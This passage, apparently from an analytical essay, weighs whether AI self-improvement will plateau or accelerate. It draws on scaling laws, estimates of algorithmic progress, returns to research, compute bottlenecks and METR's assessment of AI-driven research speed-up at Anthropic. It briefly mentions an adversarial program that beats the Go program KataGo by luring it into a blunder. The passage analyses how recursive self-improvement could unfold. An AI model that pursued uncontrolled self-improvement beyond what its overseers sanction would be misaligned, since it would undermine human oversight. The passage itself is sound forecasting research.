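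That slow rate somewhat supports Cannell's view that neural networks are already about as good as they will get. But Patel and Han point out that much research on models has gone into making very large runs possible, by stopping training from breaking down or running out of memory. An experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP shows little of the benefit of that work. They also suspect that careful data selection matters less for large networks, which have room to store low-quality text along with the good.

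Better data does not make the learner itself more intelligent, so Chollet's optimality bound does not limit gains from better data. These gains may have their own limit, because people can only sort and clean the existing internet so many times. Whether AI-written text can replace text from the internet is an open question.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) measures progress by what models can do. Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right, so no single benchmark covers a long period. The paper uses the overlaps between benchmarks to put every model and benchmark on one scale. If one model was tested on benchmarks A and B and another on B and C, their results on B connect all three. By comparing the computation used to train equally capable models, the paper estimates that algorithms became about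 six times more efficient each year.

| Estimate | Period | What had to stay equal | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2012–2023 | loss on standard texts | 2.7-fold (1.8 to 6.3) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | loss, counting known changes only | 2.1-fold |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | score on easy benchmarks, at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.9-fold, data included |
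| Ho and colleagues | up to 2025 | position on a scale built from many benchmarks | about 6-fold |

The newest estimate at the frontier, sixfold, is also the highest, but that doesn't prove that progress sped up, since the four estimates measure different things. It is still within the range that Ho's team gave in 2024. *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* gives a much higher estimate of how quickly later models match an earlier one with less computation. A commenter objected that this result depends on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose makers used enormous amounts of computation to make up for inefficient algorithms. If so, matching those models with 60 times less computation doesn't mean that the best algorithms have improved by that much.

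### A loop with no new hardware

Algorithmic gains that depend on scale are a problem for an AI that can improve its software but can't get more chips. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for training runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better algorithms might have raised efficiency only 20-fold. A developer limited to runs of that size would have missed nearly all of the thousandfold gains that the leading companies made. A self-improving AI on fixed hardware would be in a similar position, although it would start from a far larger scale. It might also overlook good ideas, since a change that helps only in large runs can look useless in a small experiment.

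Scale also distorts the historical trend. If a company discovered nothing new but trained a larger Transformer every year, its algorithm would appear to improve by about 63 per cent a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with the previous year's Transformer. This is because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the size of the training run. Progress measured against an LSTM could therefore continue steadily for years after researchers had run out of ideas. This is the best reason for someone who believes in the plateau to distrust the long-run figures.

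Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to show how much difference this makes. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 algorithms would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, so the new algorithms look about 3.3 times as efficient. If the company had instead used the 2026 algorithms with the 2025 budget, it might have produced a weaker model. The 2025 algorithms could match that model with 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the gain on fixed hardware would be 2.5-fold.

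Davidson thinks companies probably measure progress over short periods like this one, and therefore that the correction is small. In this example it lowers the growth rate of efficiency by about a quarter. Whether that is small depends on the strength of the feedback, which Davidson measures by the ratio given earlier as λ/β. The correction would reduce an apparent ratio of 1.5 to about 1.1, and improvement would still speed up, but it would reduce an apparent ratio of 1.2 to about 0.9, and each doubling would take longer than the last. Davidson asks AI companies to publish the measurements that would settle the matter.

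### Better models on similar budgets

The figures that Kaplan released in December 2026 are harder to reconcile with the plateau argument. The Claude models of 2026 were vastly more capable than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Yet most of them were trained with under 10²⁶ FLOP, less than five times the outside estimates for GPT-4. Larger training runs can't explain most of that difference, and Kaplan concludes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities. *My picture of the present in AI* puts its share at perhaps 60 or 80 per cent.

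*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Kaplan also thinks a company could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run. If so, scale-dependent gains are not a serious obstacle for a loop on fixed hardware. Kaplan adds that computation is still perhaps the most important resource for research, because running experiments and generating artificial training data use a great deal of it.

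Anthropic scores its models on its own version of the index that grew out of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. If progress were levelling off, the number of points gained per year should be falling. From the scores and dates that 机器之心 gives, it works out as follows:

| Period | Models compared | Scores | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 to February 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 130 to 140.5 | 16 |
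| February 2025 to June 2026 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Fable 5 | 140.5 to 169.9 | 22 |
| June to August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 | 169.9 to 174.6 | 28 |
| August to November 2026 | two unreleased models | 175.8 to 186.3 | 42 |

The periods are short, the models differ in size, and a point does not correspond to a fixed amount of useful work. Larger training runs may explain part of the rise from Sonnet to Fable. But Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain Anthropic's recent acceleration. By April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures, and attributed it to models trained to reason step by step.

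OpenAI's figures show a sharper change. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

The jump has several possible explanations other than a burst of new ideas. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of saved-up research at once. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, though OpenAI concedes that its sample of code is small. Raschka would like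 to see the same chart with training compute in place of dates, since loss could fall because of better algorithms or just larger training runs.

If gw is right, the average slope over the whole period is more informative than the recent one. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.91 to 0.76, or 0.04 a year. Even on this reading, pretraining stalled for a while and then caught up, which is the opposite of what we would expect near a ceiling.

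### Scaling laws and the floor on prediction error

Researchers can predict fairly well how far the loss will fall when a company trains a larger network on more text. The DeepMind team of 2022, led by Jordan Hoffmann, fitted this formula to more than 400 training runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is how many adjustable numbers the network has, and D is how many tokens it reads. The second term is the loss from having too small a network, and the third is the loss from having too little data. They shrink as powers of N and D, with exponents of 0.34 and 0.28 respectively. The first term, E, is the irreducible loss, which stays the same however large the run. The team estimated it at 1.69.

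If the developer divides the computation C between size and data in the best way, the last two terms together shrink in proportion to 1/C^0.154. Hoffmann's estimates then give:

| Training computation | Loss above the floor | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 0.45 | 2.14 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.22 | 1.91 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.11 | 1.80 |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 0.05 | 1.74 |

A hundred times more computation roughly halves the part above the floor. The right-hand column looks like a plateau, and the middle column shows the same improvement each time.

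The floor exists because text is partly unpredictable. After "My sister's name is", no amount of intelligence can identify the next word if nothing earlier in the text reveals it. A minimum loss of 1.69 means that even a perfect predictor would, on average, be as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 5.4 equally likely tokens (e^1.69). Researchers estimate the floor by extrapolating from the curve, and a 2024 reanalysis of the same runs put it at 1.82. The floor also depends on the text and how it is divided into tokens. Computer code, which is more repetitive than ordinary prose, has a lower floor.

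This uncertainty makes it hard to judge from the loss alone how much better an algorithm has become, because the same drop represents a larger gain when the floor is closer. If the exponent of 0.154 holds for OpenAI's code, the drop from 0.91 to 0.76 is equivalent to using about 3 times as much effective compute with a floor of zero, about 19 times as much with a floor of 0.5, and about 3,400 times as much with a floor of 0.7.

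A scaling law also applies to only one kind of network and training method. One reader of *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an essay that predicts a plateau, raised this objection to using scaling laws as evidence against algorithmic progress. When Transformers replaced LSTMs, researchers moved to a steeper curve. Diminishing returns along one curve don't show that there are no others. Only E would be the same for every method, if the text and the tokens stay the same.

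### Why a floor on loss is not a ceiling on skill

The loss is an average over every token, and most tokens have little to do with difficult thinking. Suppose a 1,000-token proof contains one token that a reader can predict only by solving the hard step. A model that gives the correct token a probability of 1 per cent has a loss of 4.6 on that token, while a model that gives it 99 per cent has a loss of 0.01. Averaged over the whole proof, the difference is less than 0.005, or about a quarter of one per cent of a typical loss of 1.8. A model that nearly always fails at the hard step would therefore be almost indistinguishable, on a chart of total loss, from one that nearly always succeeds.

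Small differences per token also add up. GPT-4's loss of 0.91 means that it typically gave the correct token in OpenAI's code a probability of about 40 per cent. A model with a loss of 0.76 typically gives it about 47 per cent. Over a file of 1,000 tokens, the second model gives the exact text a probability about 10⁶⁵ times higher. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and that the company expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.7. As Yudkowsky remarked when the chart came out, nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

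Skill can also rise while the loss stays still. The pretraining loss does not register what a model gains afterwards from reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives the following figures from Kaplan's charts:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
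| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI and Anthropic use different test data, so their losses can't be compared. Among OpenAI's models, o3 was 22 points ahead of GPT-4o with practically the same loss, and well ahead of GPT-4.5, which had a clearly lower loss. Anthropic tested its own models in their best configuration and OpenAI's in the public one, but that can't explain differences between models from the same company.

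Predicting text well can also take more ability than writing it. Yudkowsky's example is a web page that lists the product of two large prime numbers, followed by the primes. The writer only had to multiply the primes, but predicting them requires factoring the product, which is far harder. Similarly, a scientist can copy an experiment's result from an instrument, but a predictor has to work it out from chemistry. A model that predicted human writing as well as possible would therefore be much better than human writers at many things. Its remaining loss would come from facts that no one could infer, such as the name of a writer's sister.

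### Sorting, matrix multiplication and learning

*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* compares machine learning with sorting a list. BubbleSort dates from 1956 and the much faster QuickSort from 1959, while later methods such as Timsort, from 2002, brought only slight gains. If learning algorithms follow the same path, the big improvements come early and only small ones follow.

Mathematicians can prove that the best algorithms for sorting by comparison have little room left to improve. A list of n items can start in n! different orders (n × (n − 1) × ... × 1). Comparing two items has two possible outcomes, so in the worst case it rules out no more than half of the remaining orders. Any method that works by comparing items therefore needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case, which is about 18.5 million for a million items. BubbleSort, which repeatedly swaps neighbours that are in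 the wrong order, can need 500 billion. Merge sort, which John von Neumann described in 1945, never needs more than 19 million. That is about 26,000 times fewer than BubbleSort's worst case and within 3 per cent of the limit, so no other comparison method can improve much on merge sort's worst case.

Even this limit covers only methods that compare items. It doesn't apply to a program that sorts whole numbers by their digits, as a postal worker sorts letters by postcode. Timsort does compare items, but it can need fewer comparisons because it takes advantage of stretches that are already in order, which are common in real data. It finishes a completely sorted list of a million items after about a million comparisons instead of 19 million.

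Matrix multiplication, which takes up most of the work in a neural network, has a very different history. For two n × n tables, Volker Strassen cut the school method's n³ steps to about n^2.81 in 1969, and by 2024 mathematicians had lowered the exponent to 2.3713. It can't fall below 2, because just reading the tables takes about n² steps, but nobody knows whether 2 is achievable. For tables with 10,000 rows, the school method takes 10¹² steps, Strassen's about 1.7 × 10¹¹, and a method at the lower limit would take 10⁸, ignoring constant factors. But those constants are so large for the methods with the lowest exponents that they would only be faster on tables too large for any computer. Practical progress has been slower, but it hasn't stopped. In 2025 AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and tests programs, found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers with 48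 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method needs.

To see which history is more typical, Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson surveyed 113 families of algorithms in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), where a family means all the known methods for one problem. About half had improved little or not at all since the first method, so early plateaus are common but far from universal. Another 14 per cent had improved so much that it changed what people could use them for. On problems of moderate size, between 30 and 43 per cent of families had gained at least as much from better algorithms as from better hardware.

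Learning algorithms have clearly been among the fast-improving kinds of algorithm so far. But their progress has come in rare leaps, and the improvements to Transformers that Gundlach and colleagues tested added up to less than a tenfold gain. Transformers seem to be getting close to their best, but the next family of designs could still be better. Years of refining LSTMs gave no sign that Transformers were coming. The essay's author considers the argument from algorithms the essay's weakest, but would be surprised if researchers had missed a huge improvement in forty years of work on neural networks. However, Transformers arrived only after about thirty of those years.

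The case of sorting is conclusive because sorting has an exact definition and a limit that anyone can calculate. Nobody has proved a useful lower bound on the computation needed to learn a language or discover a theorem, so a decade of slow progress could mean either that a field has reached its limit or that a better algorithm has yet to be found, as was true of matrix multiplication before Strassen's algorithm.

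Another reply is that intelligence consists of many algorithms. A capable mind searches, plans, remembers, estimates and checks its own work, and these abilities would not all reach their limits at the same time. If half of the algorithms had already stopped improving, as in Sherry and Thompson's survey, the others could still advance. The weakness of this reply, familiar to computer engineers, is that a few algorithms that can't be improved could hold back the whole system. If half of the time on a job goes to steps that nobody can speed up, making the other steps instantaneous only doubles the job's speed. However, this limits speed more than results, and a clever enough system may find a way to do the job without the slow steps.

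What a learner can do depends on what it has learned, even if, as someone who believes in the plateau could argue, the many skills all come from one general learning method that has nearly reached its limit. A clerk who knows only bubble sort and one who has learned merge sort may have equally good brains, but the second could sort a million cards 26,000 times faster.

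## Whether AI research done by AI is meeting diminishing returns

AI research could slow to a crawl even if learning algorithms still have plenty of room to improve. Good ideas might become so hard to find that even a huge workforce of AI researchers makes little progress, or the researchers might have plenty of ideas but too few chips to test them. On a chart of AI capabilities, either problem could look the same as a ceiling on algorithms, but neither would mean that the brain is near-optimal.

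### Three ways for the loop to slow down

A company could tell these causes apart by changing one input to its research at a time.

| Cause of the slowdown | Effect of twice as many AI researchers | Effect of twice as many chips for experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms are near their ceiling | almost none | almost none |
| Ideas are getting harder to find | faster progress for a while | faster progress for a while |
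| Too little computing power for experiments | almost none | much faster progress |

Near a ceiling, rival teams' best methods would also be about equally efficient, because no team could stay ahead for long. If ideas were getting harder to find, each improvement would take more work than the last, but enough extra effort would restore the old pace. If a shortage of chips were the problem, untested ideas would pile up, and progress would be fastest on questions that can be answered with small experiments that need little compute. The published evidence is less direct than these signs, and two or more causes may be acting together.

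### What a doubling of research brings

Economists describe how quickly ideas get harder to find with a number called the returns to research. It is the number of times a technology's performance doubles when the total work ever done on it doubles, and it corresponds to the ratio λ/β in the growth equations. Suppose researchers have put 1,000 working years into a piece of software. With returns of 2, another 1,000 years would make it four times as efficient. With returns of 0.5, doubling its efficiency would take another 3,000 years. If AI did all the research on a fixed number of chips, progress would speed up with returns above 1 and slow down below 1.

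Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho estimated the returns for several kinds of software in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). The central estimates below are from that work, as cited by Eth and Davidson in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

| Software | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
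| Solvers for logical formulas | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming, used in planning | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

Only the range for logical formulas lies entirely above 1. In computer chess, where the data were best, the estimate was 0.825. Most of these figures are therefore about as consistent with a loop that speeds up as with one that dies away. The measure of effort is also crude. For image recognition, it is the number of people who published papers on both computer vision and deep learning, regardless of their ability.

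Eth and Davidson guess that the returns for today's AI are between 1 and 4. They think techniques applied after training might double the estimates based on efficiency, and new abilities might double them again. They also note that the typical family of algorithms improved by 28 per cent a year on large problems, while the American programming workforce grew by about 7 per cent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second suggests returns of 4. But Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho warn that dividing growth rates this way overstates returns, probably by a lot for chess. The lower part of the range has better support.

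Progress could still be fast at first if returns were below 1. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, returns are 0.9 and the first doubling of AI software takes three days. The software would double about 30 times in the first year, equal to five years of progress at the 2025 rate. The second year would bring a year and a half of progress at that rate, and the third about one year.

Returns must eventually fall to zero, because no amount of research can improve AI beyond what fixed hardware allows. If the plateau argument is right, this should happen around when AI researchers match human ones. Eth and Davidson see no reason to expect a limit so close, since people were simply the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science.

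A more serious problem with these estimates is that researchers' computers were getting faster while they improved the software, so some of the progress credited to people may have come from more computing power for experiments. If the researchers account for only half of the progress, returns of 1.4 fall to 0.7, and a self-improvement loop that could not get more chips would slow down.

### Whether researchers can replace chips

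*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution, or σ. If σ is above 1, more thought about which experiments to run can make up for running fewer. If σ is below 1, the shortage of chips eventually limits research, however many researchers there are.

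For example, suppose σ is 0.5 and research effort is 2KL ÷ (K + L), where K is the number of chips and L the number of researchers, both starting at 1. Ten times as many researchers would raise effort from 1 to 1.8, and infinitely many would raise it only to 2. With ten times as many researchers, doubling their number adds 5 per cent to effort, while doubling the chips adds 83 per cent.

This limits how much AI researchers can speed up progress, but progress continues. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1, an explosion on fixed hardware is possible only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. They think this is implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

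They estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies respond by using far more computation per researcher, the two must be easy to substitute for each other. The resulting estimate was 2.58. At that value, when pay rises by 10 per cent relative to the price of computation, companies use about 28 per cent more computation per researcher.

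A second version of the model gave the opposite result. It assumes that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the company's main training runs, so it divides research computation by training computation. Training runs grew so quickly that each of these experiments became more expensive relative to researchers' pay, even though computation became cheaper. The estimate of σ was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments.

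Neither result is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computation, so they assumed it was always a third of training computation, as The Information reported for OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong. The first version is unreliable too, because adding the size of training runs to the calculation completely changed the result, which should not have happened if that version were correct.

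Which version is closer to the truth depends largely on how well small experiments predict large ones. If researchers can learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many with the same compute. But Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the most valuable improvements show their full benefit only at large scale, which makes small experiments a less reliable guide. The shortage in the second version arises because training runs keep growing. Kaplan thinks leading companies can stay below 10²⁶ FLOP per run, in which case they can run more near-frontier experiments as they add chips.

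### A year of faster progress at Anthropic

More direct evidence comes from Anthropic, where AI already does much of the work. By May 2026, Claude was reportedly writing over 80 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's software (Chen, Wang and Qu, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, 2026). For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staffing and the use of AI.

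Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4, perhaps because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

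METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI. It thought other factors contributed to the faster progress of late 2025.

This is hard to reconcile with a nearby ceiling. On the logistic curve, a system at half the ceiling makes only half as much progress from the same effort, so doubling the observed pace would take four times the effort. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Lorica adds that this assessment covers only the next year.

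Outsiders cannot check this finding because Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks and most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. The result also can't show how self-improvement would proceed without new hardware, because Anthropic was not working with a fixed number of chips.

The restriction to well-specified tasks also matters because benchmark scores could keep rising while self-improvement stalls on work that is hard to judge, such as choosing which research problems are worth pursuing. Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers on self-improvement and concluded that the recurring obstacle is the lack of a reliable way to tell whether a change is an improvement. This supports Ord's view that performance might level off where no program can check the answers. Without outside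 feedback, a model that revises its own reasoning may even make it worse.

### Ten times the labour for twice the progress

AI has to make researchers much more than twice as fast to double overall progress, and Cotra (2026) estimated how much faster in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

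Capabilities grow through better algorithms and more training computation. If only algorithmic progress speeds up, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall rate of growth. For example, if algorithms normally provide 60 per cent of the growth, they would have to provide 160 per cent of the old total, which is about 2.7 times their usual contribution. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 for this multiple.

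Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally and computation stays the same, progress rises with the square root of labour, so speeding it up 2 to 3 times takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Researchers who work faster also use up the easier ideas sooner. Cotra thinks that after several months of this, the necessary increase in labour may be about tenfold, as if each researcher did ten days' work every day. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, close to her estimate.

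METR (2026) had published a more limited calculation in July. If researchers once spent half their time coding and now produce eight times as much code of the same quality, their total output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. This calculation leaves out any help with the rest of their work. Cotra's calculation assumes that labour and experiments substitute for each other moderately well, with σ equal to 1. If σ is lower, doubling progress would take even more labour, or might be impossible without more chips.

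Needing ten times the labour for twice the progress is a steeply diminishing return. The loop can still continue as long as AI keeps supplying the labour cheaply, but according to Cotra, researchers have to keep getting faster just to maintain the new pace. If their speed-up stayed at tenfold, progress would gradually slow as ideas got harder to find.

### Naam's estimate of the loop

Less than six weeks before METR's assessment, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop of AI improving AI was far too weak to run away. He estimated that it would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger to sustain itself". He expects AI to improve incredibly fast compared with almost any other technology, but argues that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, so better AI may be needed just to stop progress from slowing.

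The strength of a loop is the size of the further gain that each gain in AI leads to, as a fraction of the first gain. A loop sustains itself if its strength is at least 1. On this scale, Naam's estimate puts the present loop between 0.1 and 0.2. At 0.2, a gain of 100 units made without AI's help leads to 20 more, which lead to 4 more, and so on, for a total of 125. At 0.1, the total is about 111. AI's help would therefore make progress 11 to 25 per cent faster once all the further gains had been made. In general, a loop of strength s below 1 multiplies progress by 1 ÷ (1 − s), which grows without limit as s approaches 1.

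METR's figures allow a rough check of this. If 80 per cent of the speed-up came from AI, progress without AI would have been 1.18 times the old rate instead of 1.9. AI therefore multiplied progress by about 1.6, which implies a strength of 0.38. The same sum for METR's other estimates gives:

| Speed-up | Speed-up without AI's share | Implied strength of the loop | How many times stronger it would have to be |
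|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest) | 1.02 | 0.07 | 14 |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.08 | 0.23 | 4.4 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 1.18 | 0.38 | 2.6 |
| 2.9 (highest) | 1.38 | 0.52 | 1.9 |

By METR's main estimate, the loop is two to four times as strong as Naam thought, but still too weak to sustain itself. The estimate that includes other developers is close to Naam's. METR's result therefore casts more doubt on his estimate than on his conclusion.

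The check assumes that the effects show up fully within a year, which may not be true. AI's help grew quickly during that year, so part of the speed-up could fade as the easier ideas run out. But the loop could also get stronger if AI took over the rest of the work, because the steps people still do at their old speed limit the overall pace. In Patel (2026), *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects such full automation to fit so much progress into one year that AI will at least match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

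The figure illustrating Naam's claim cites a model from the Elasticity Institute, a new group of economists whose work is the basis for a game, Paradigm's *RSI Simulator*. The model estimates each effect in the loop separately and then combines them. In a July note for METR (2026), two of the model's nine authors call their choice of numbers "very loose" and a first draft. They are least sure how much algorithmic progress speeds up as AI becomes more capable, the effect that matters most here. They list many reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out, including shortages of data and computation, but they find none of the evidence overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

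Naam also wrote in September that there were no signs of acceleration, which was a reasonable reading of the public record. According to Mowshowitz, scores for released models can fit a single jump in spring 2026 followed by progress at the old rate, and a lasting acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. Naam had asked for better data and acknowledged that he might be wrong.

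### Thorstad and Chollet on growth

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues more generally that the leading defences of an intelligence explosion assume rapid, sustained growth without enough evidence. For example, David Chalmers assumes that an increase in intelligence brings a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Intelligence would grow exponentially if a gain of 10 per cent always made another gain of 10 per cent possible, but if the gains shrank quickly enough, they would add up to a limited total.

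Thorstad gives several reasons to expect gains to shrink. Ideas get harder to find, some part of the process usually becomes a bottleneck, and exponential increases in computing power have often brought only linear improvements in performance, as in chess ratings. The last reason depends on the scale used to measure performance, since a linear rise in chess ratings is an exponential rise in the odds of winning.

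Ideas can become much harder to find while returns to research stay well above 1. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that by 2014, doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. But that increase amounts to only about four doublings of effort, while the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, which implies returns of around 5. Eth and Davidson cite similar estimates of 5 to 7 for the cost of computing, though these may be too high because larger factories and manufacturing experience also lowered costs.

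Thorstad's argument about the burden of proof is stronger. A claim that AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people needs evidence that growth will continue over that range. METR has evidence of one year at twice the usual pace, which makes some acceleration more plausible but is weak evidence about what happens several orders of magnitude later.

In his 2017 essay, Chollet argued that science is already a self-improving system, since discoveries lead to better instruments, computers and methods for making more of them. He estimated that the number of researchers doubles every 15 to 20 years, so there were roughly six to ten times as many in 2000 as in 1950, but he thought physics advanced no more in that period than in the previous half-century. He argued that the first people in a field find the easiest results, and that as a field grows, sharing knowledge gets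 harder and learning the field takes longer.

How much science has advanced is a matter of judgement, because there is no agreed unit for discoveries. Progress might look linear if measured by revolutions in physics, but it would look exponential if measured by the number of transistors. Chollet's example shows that a system can build on its own results without growing explosively, but not that every such system must grow linearly.

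Yudkowsky replied that science never improved scientists' brains, whereas a discovery about AI software lets the same chips run better AI researchers, or more of them. This is a good reason not to treat the history of science as a forecast for AI. But the feedback may still be too weak to prevent diminishing returns, because ideas could get harder to find faster than AI researchers improve. At Anthropic, the feedback accounted for most of a doubling in pace within a year, although people still did part of the research.

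### A weak loop under a high ceiling

Naam, Thorstad and Chollet, in his 2017 essay, all make arguments about how much each improvement helps to produce the next. They could be right even if the brain were a million times less efficient than the best possible learner. Chollet's later claim about an optimality bound is separate, and either of his claims could be true without the other.

| | Ceiling close to human level | Ceiling far above human level |
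|---|---|---|
| **Weak loop** | slow progress, then a plateau near human level | slow progress that continues far past people |
| **Strong loop** | rapid progress, then a plateau near human level | intelligence explosion |

Suppose that today's AI is about as capable as a person and that the best possible algorithms are only ten times as efficient as today's. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, from sixfold a year to 36-fold, algorithms would reach that limit in under eight months, ignoring any slowing near it. The acceleration that METR measured would continue into 2027 and then stop, as the plateau argument predicts. If the best possible algorithms were instead a billion times as efficient as today's, and AI did nothing to speed up research, progress would continue at sixfold a year until 2038.

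## Tasks on which machines do or do not surpass the best people

Better algorithms and more researchers help little with a task that people already do about as well as it can be done. If most important tasks were like that, the plateau argument would not need to assume a limit on algorithms, because even a vastly more intelligent AI would get much the same results as the best people. How much better than the best people a machine could do varies enormously from task to task, and for some tasks nobody knows.

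### Games

Machines cannot surpass the best people at noughts and crosses. The game has fewer than 6,000 possible positions, most children learn never to lose, and two players who make no mistakes always draw. Checkers has far more positions, but Marion Tinsley, the dominant player from the 1950s to the early 1990s, came close to perfect play. He lost only seven games in a 45-year career, two of them to a program called Chinook. Chinook's makers proved in 2007 that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so even a perfect opponent could have beaten Tinsley only when he made one of his rare mistakes.

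Chess and Go left much more room for machines to surpass the best people. The first comparison below comes from *Complexity no Bar to AI* by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen. A draw counts as half a win.

| Players | Gap in rating | Score the gap predicts for the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Magnus Carlsen at his peak (2,882) and Komodo in 2016 (3,358) | 476 | 94% |
| Carlsen at his peak and Stockfish in 2025 (about 3,650) | about 770 | 99% |
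| Ke Jie in 2017 (about 3,650) and AlphaGo Zero (5,185) | about 1,500 | 99.98% |

These gaps are rough, because champions and programs rarely play each other and their ratings come mostly from separate pools of games. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who detects cheating at chess, estimated from the errors of players at different levels that perfect play would rate about 3,600. That is some 700 points above Carlsen but slightly below today's engines, so at least one of the scales must be off. Even so, the engines' results are probably close to the best possible. They draw so many games from the normal starting position that organisers make them begin from positions that favour one side.

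A long plateau in human skill can easily be mistaken for the limit of what is possible, as it could have been in Go in 2015. In a 2023 study, Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a strong program to grade 5.8 million moves that professionals had made since 1950. The quality of the moves hardly changed for more than sixty years, then rose soon after AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and professionals began to study how programs play. Go programs also still have weaknesses. Researchers trained an opponent that beat KataGo, a superhuman program, in more than 97 per cent of games by luring it into one kind of blunder.

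We can learn little about general intelligence from any of this if Cannell is right that Go is a tiny world, one that a very small network can predict as well as a large one. A reader of *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* objected that Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight over a map, is far more complicated, and that machines have beaten the best people at it too. OpenAI's system beat the world champions in 2019, after practicing for the equivalent of about 45,000 years. Cannell replied that one cheap processor core can simulate Dota 2, so it is still a small world, and that driving would be a better test. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are also small worlds.

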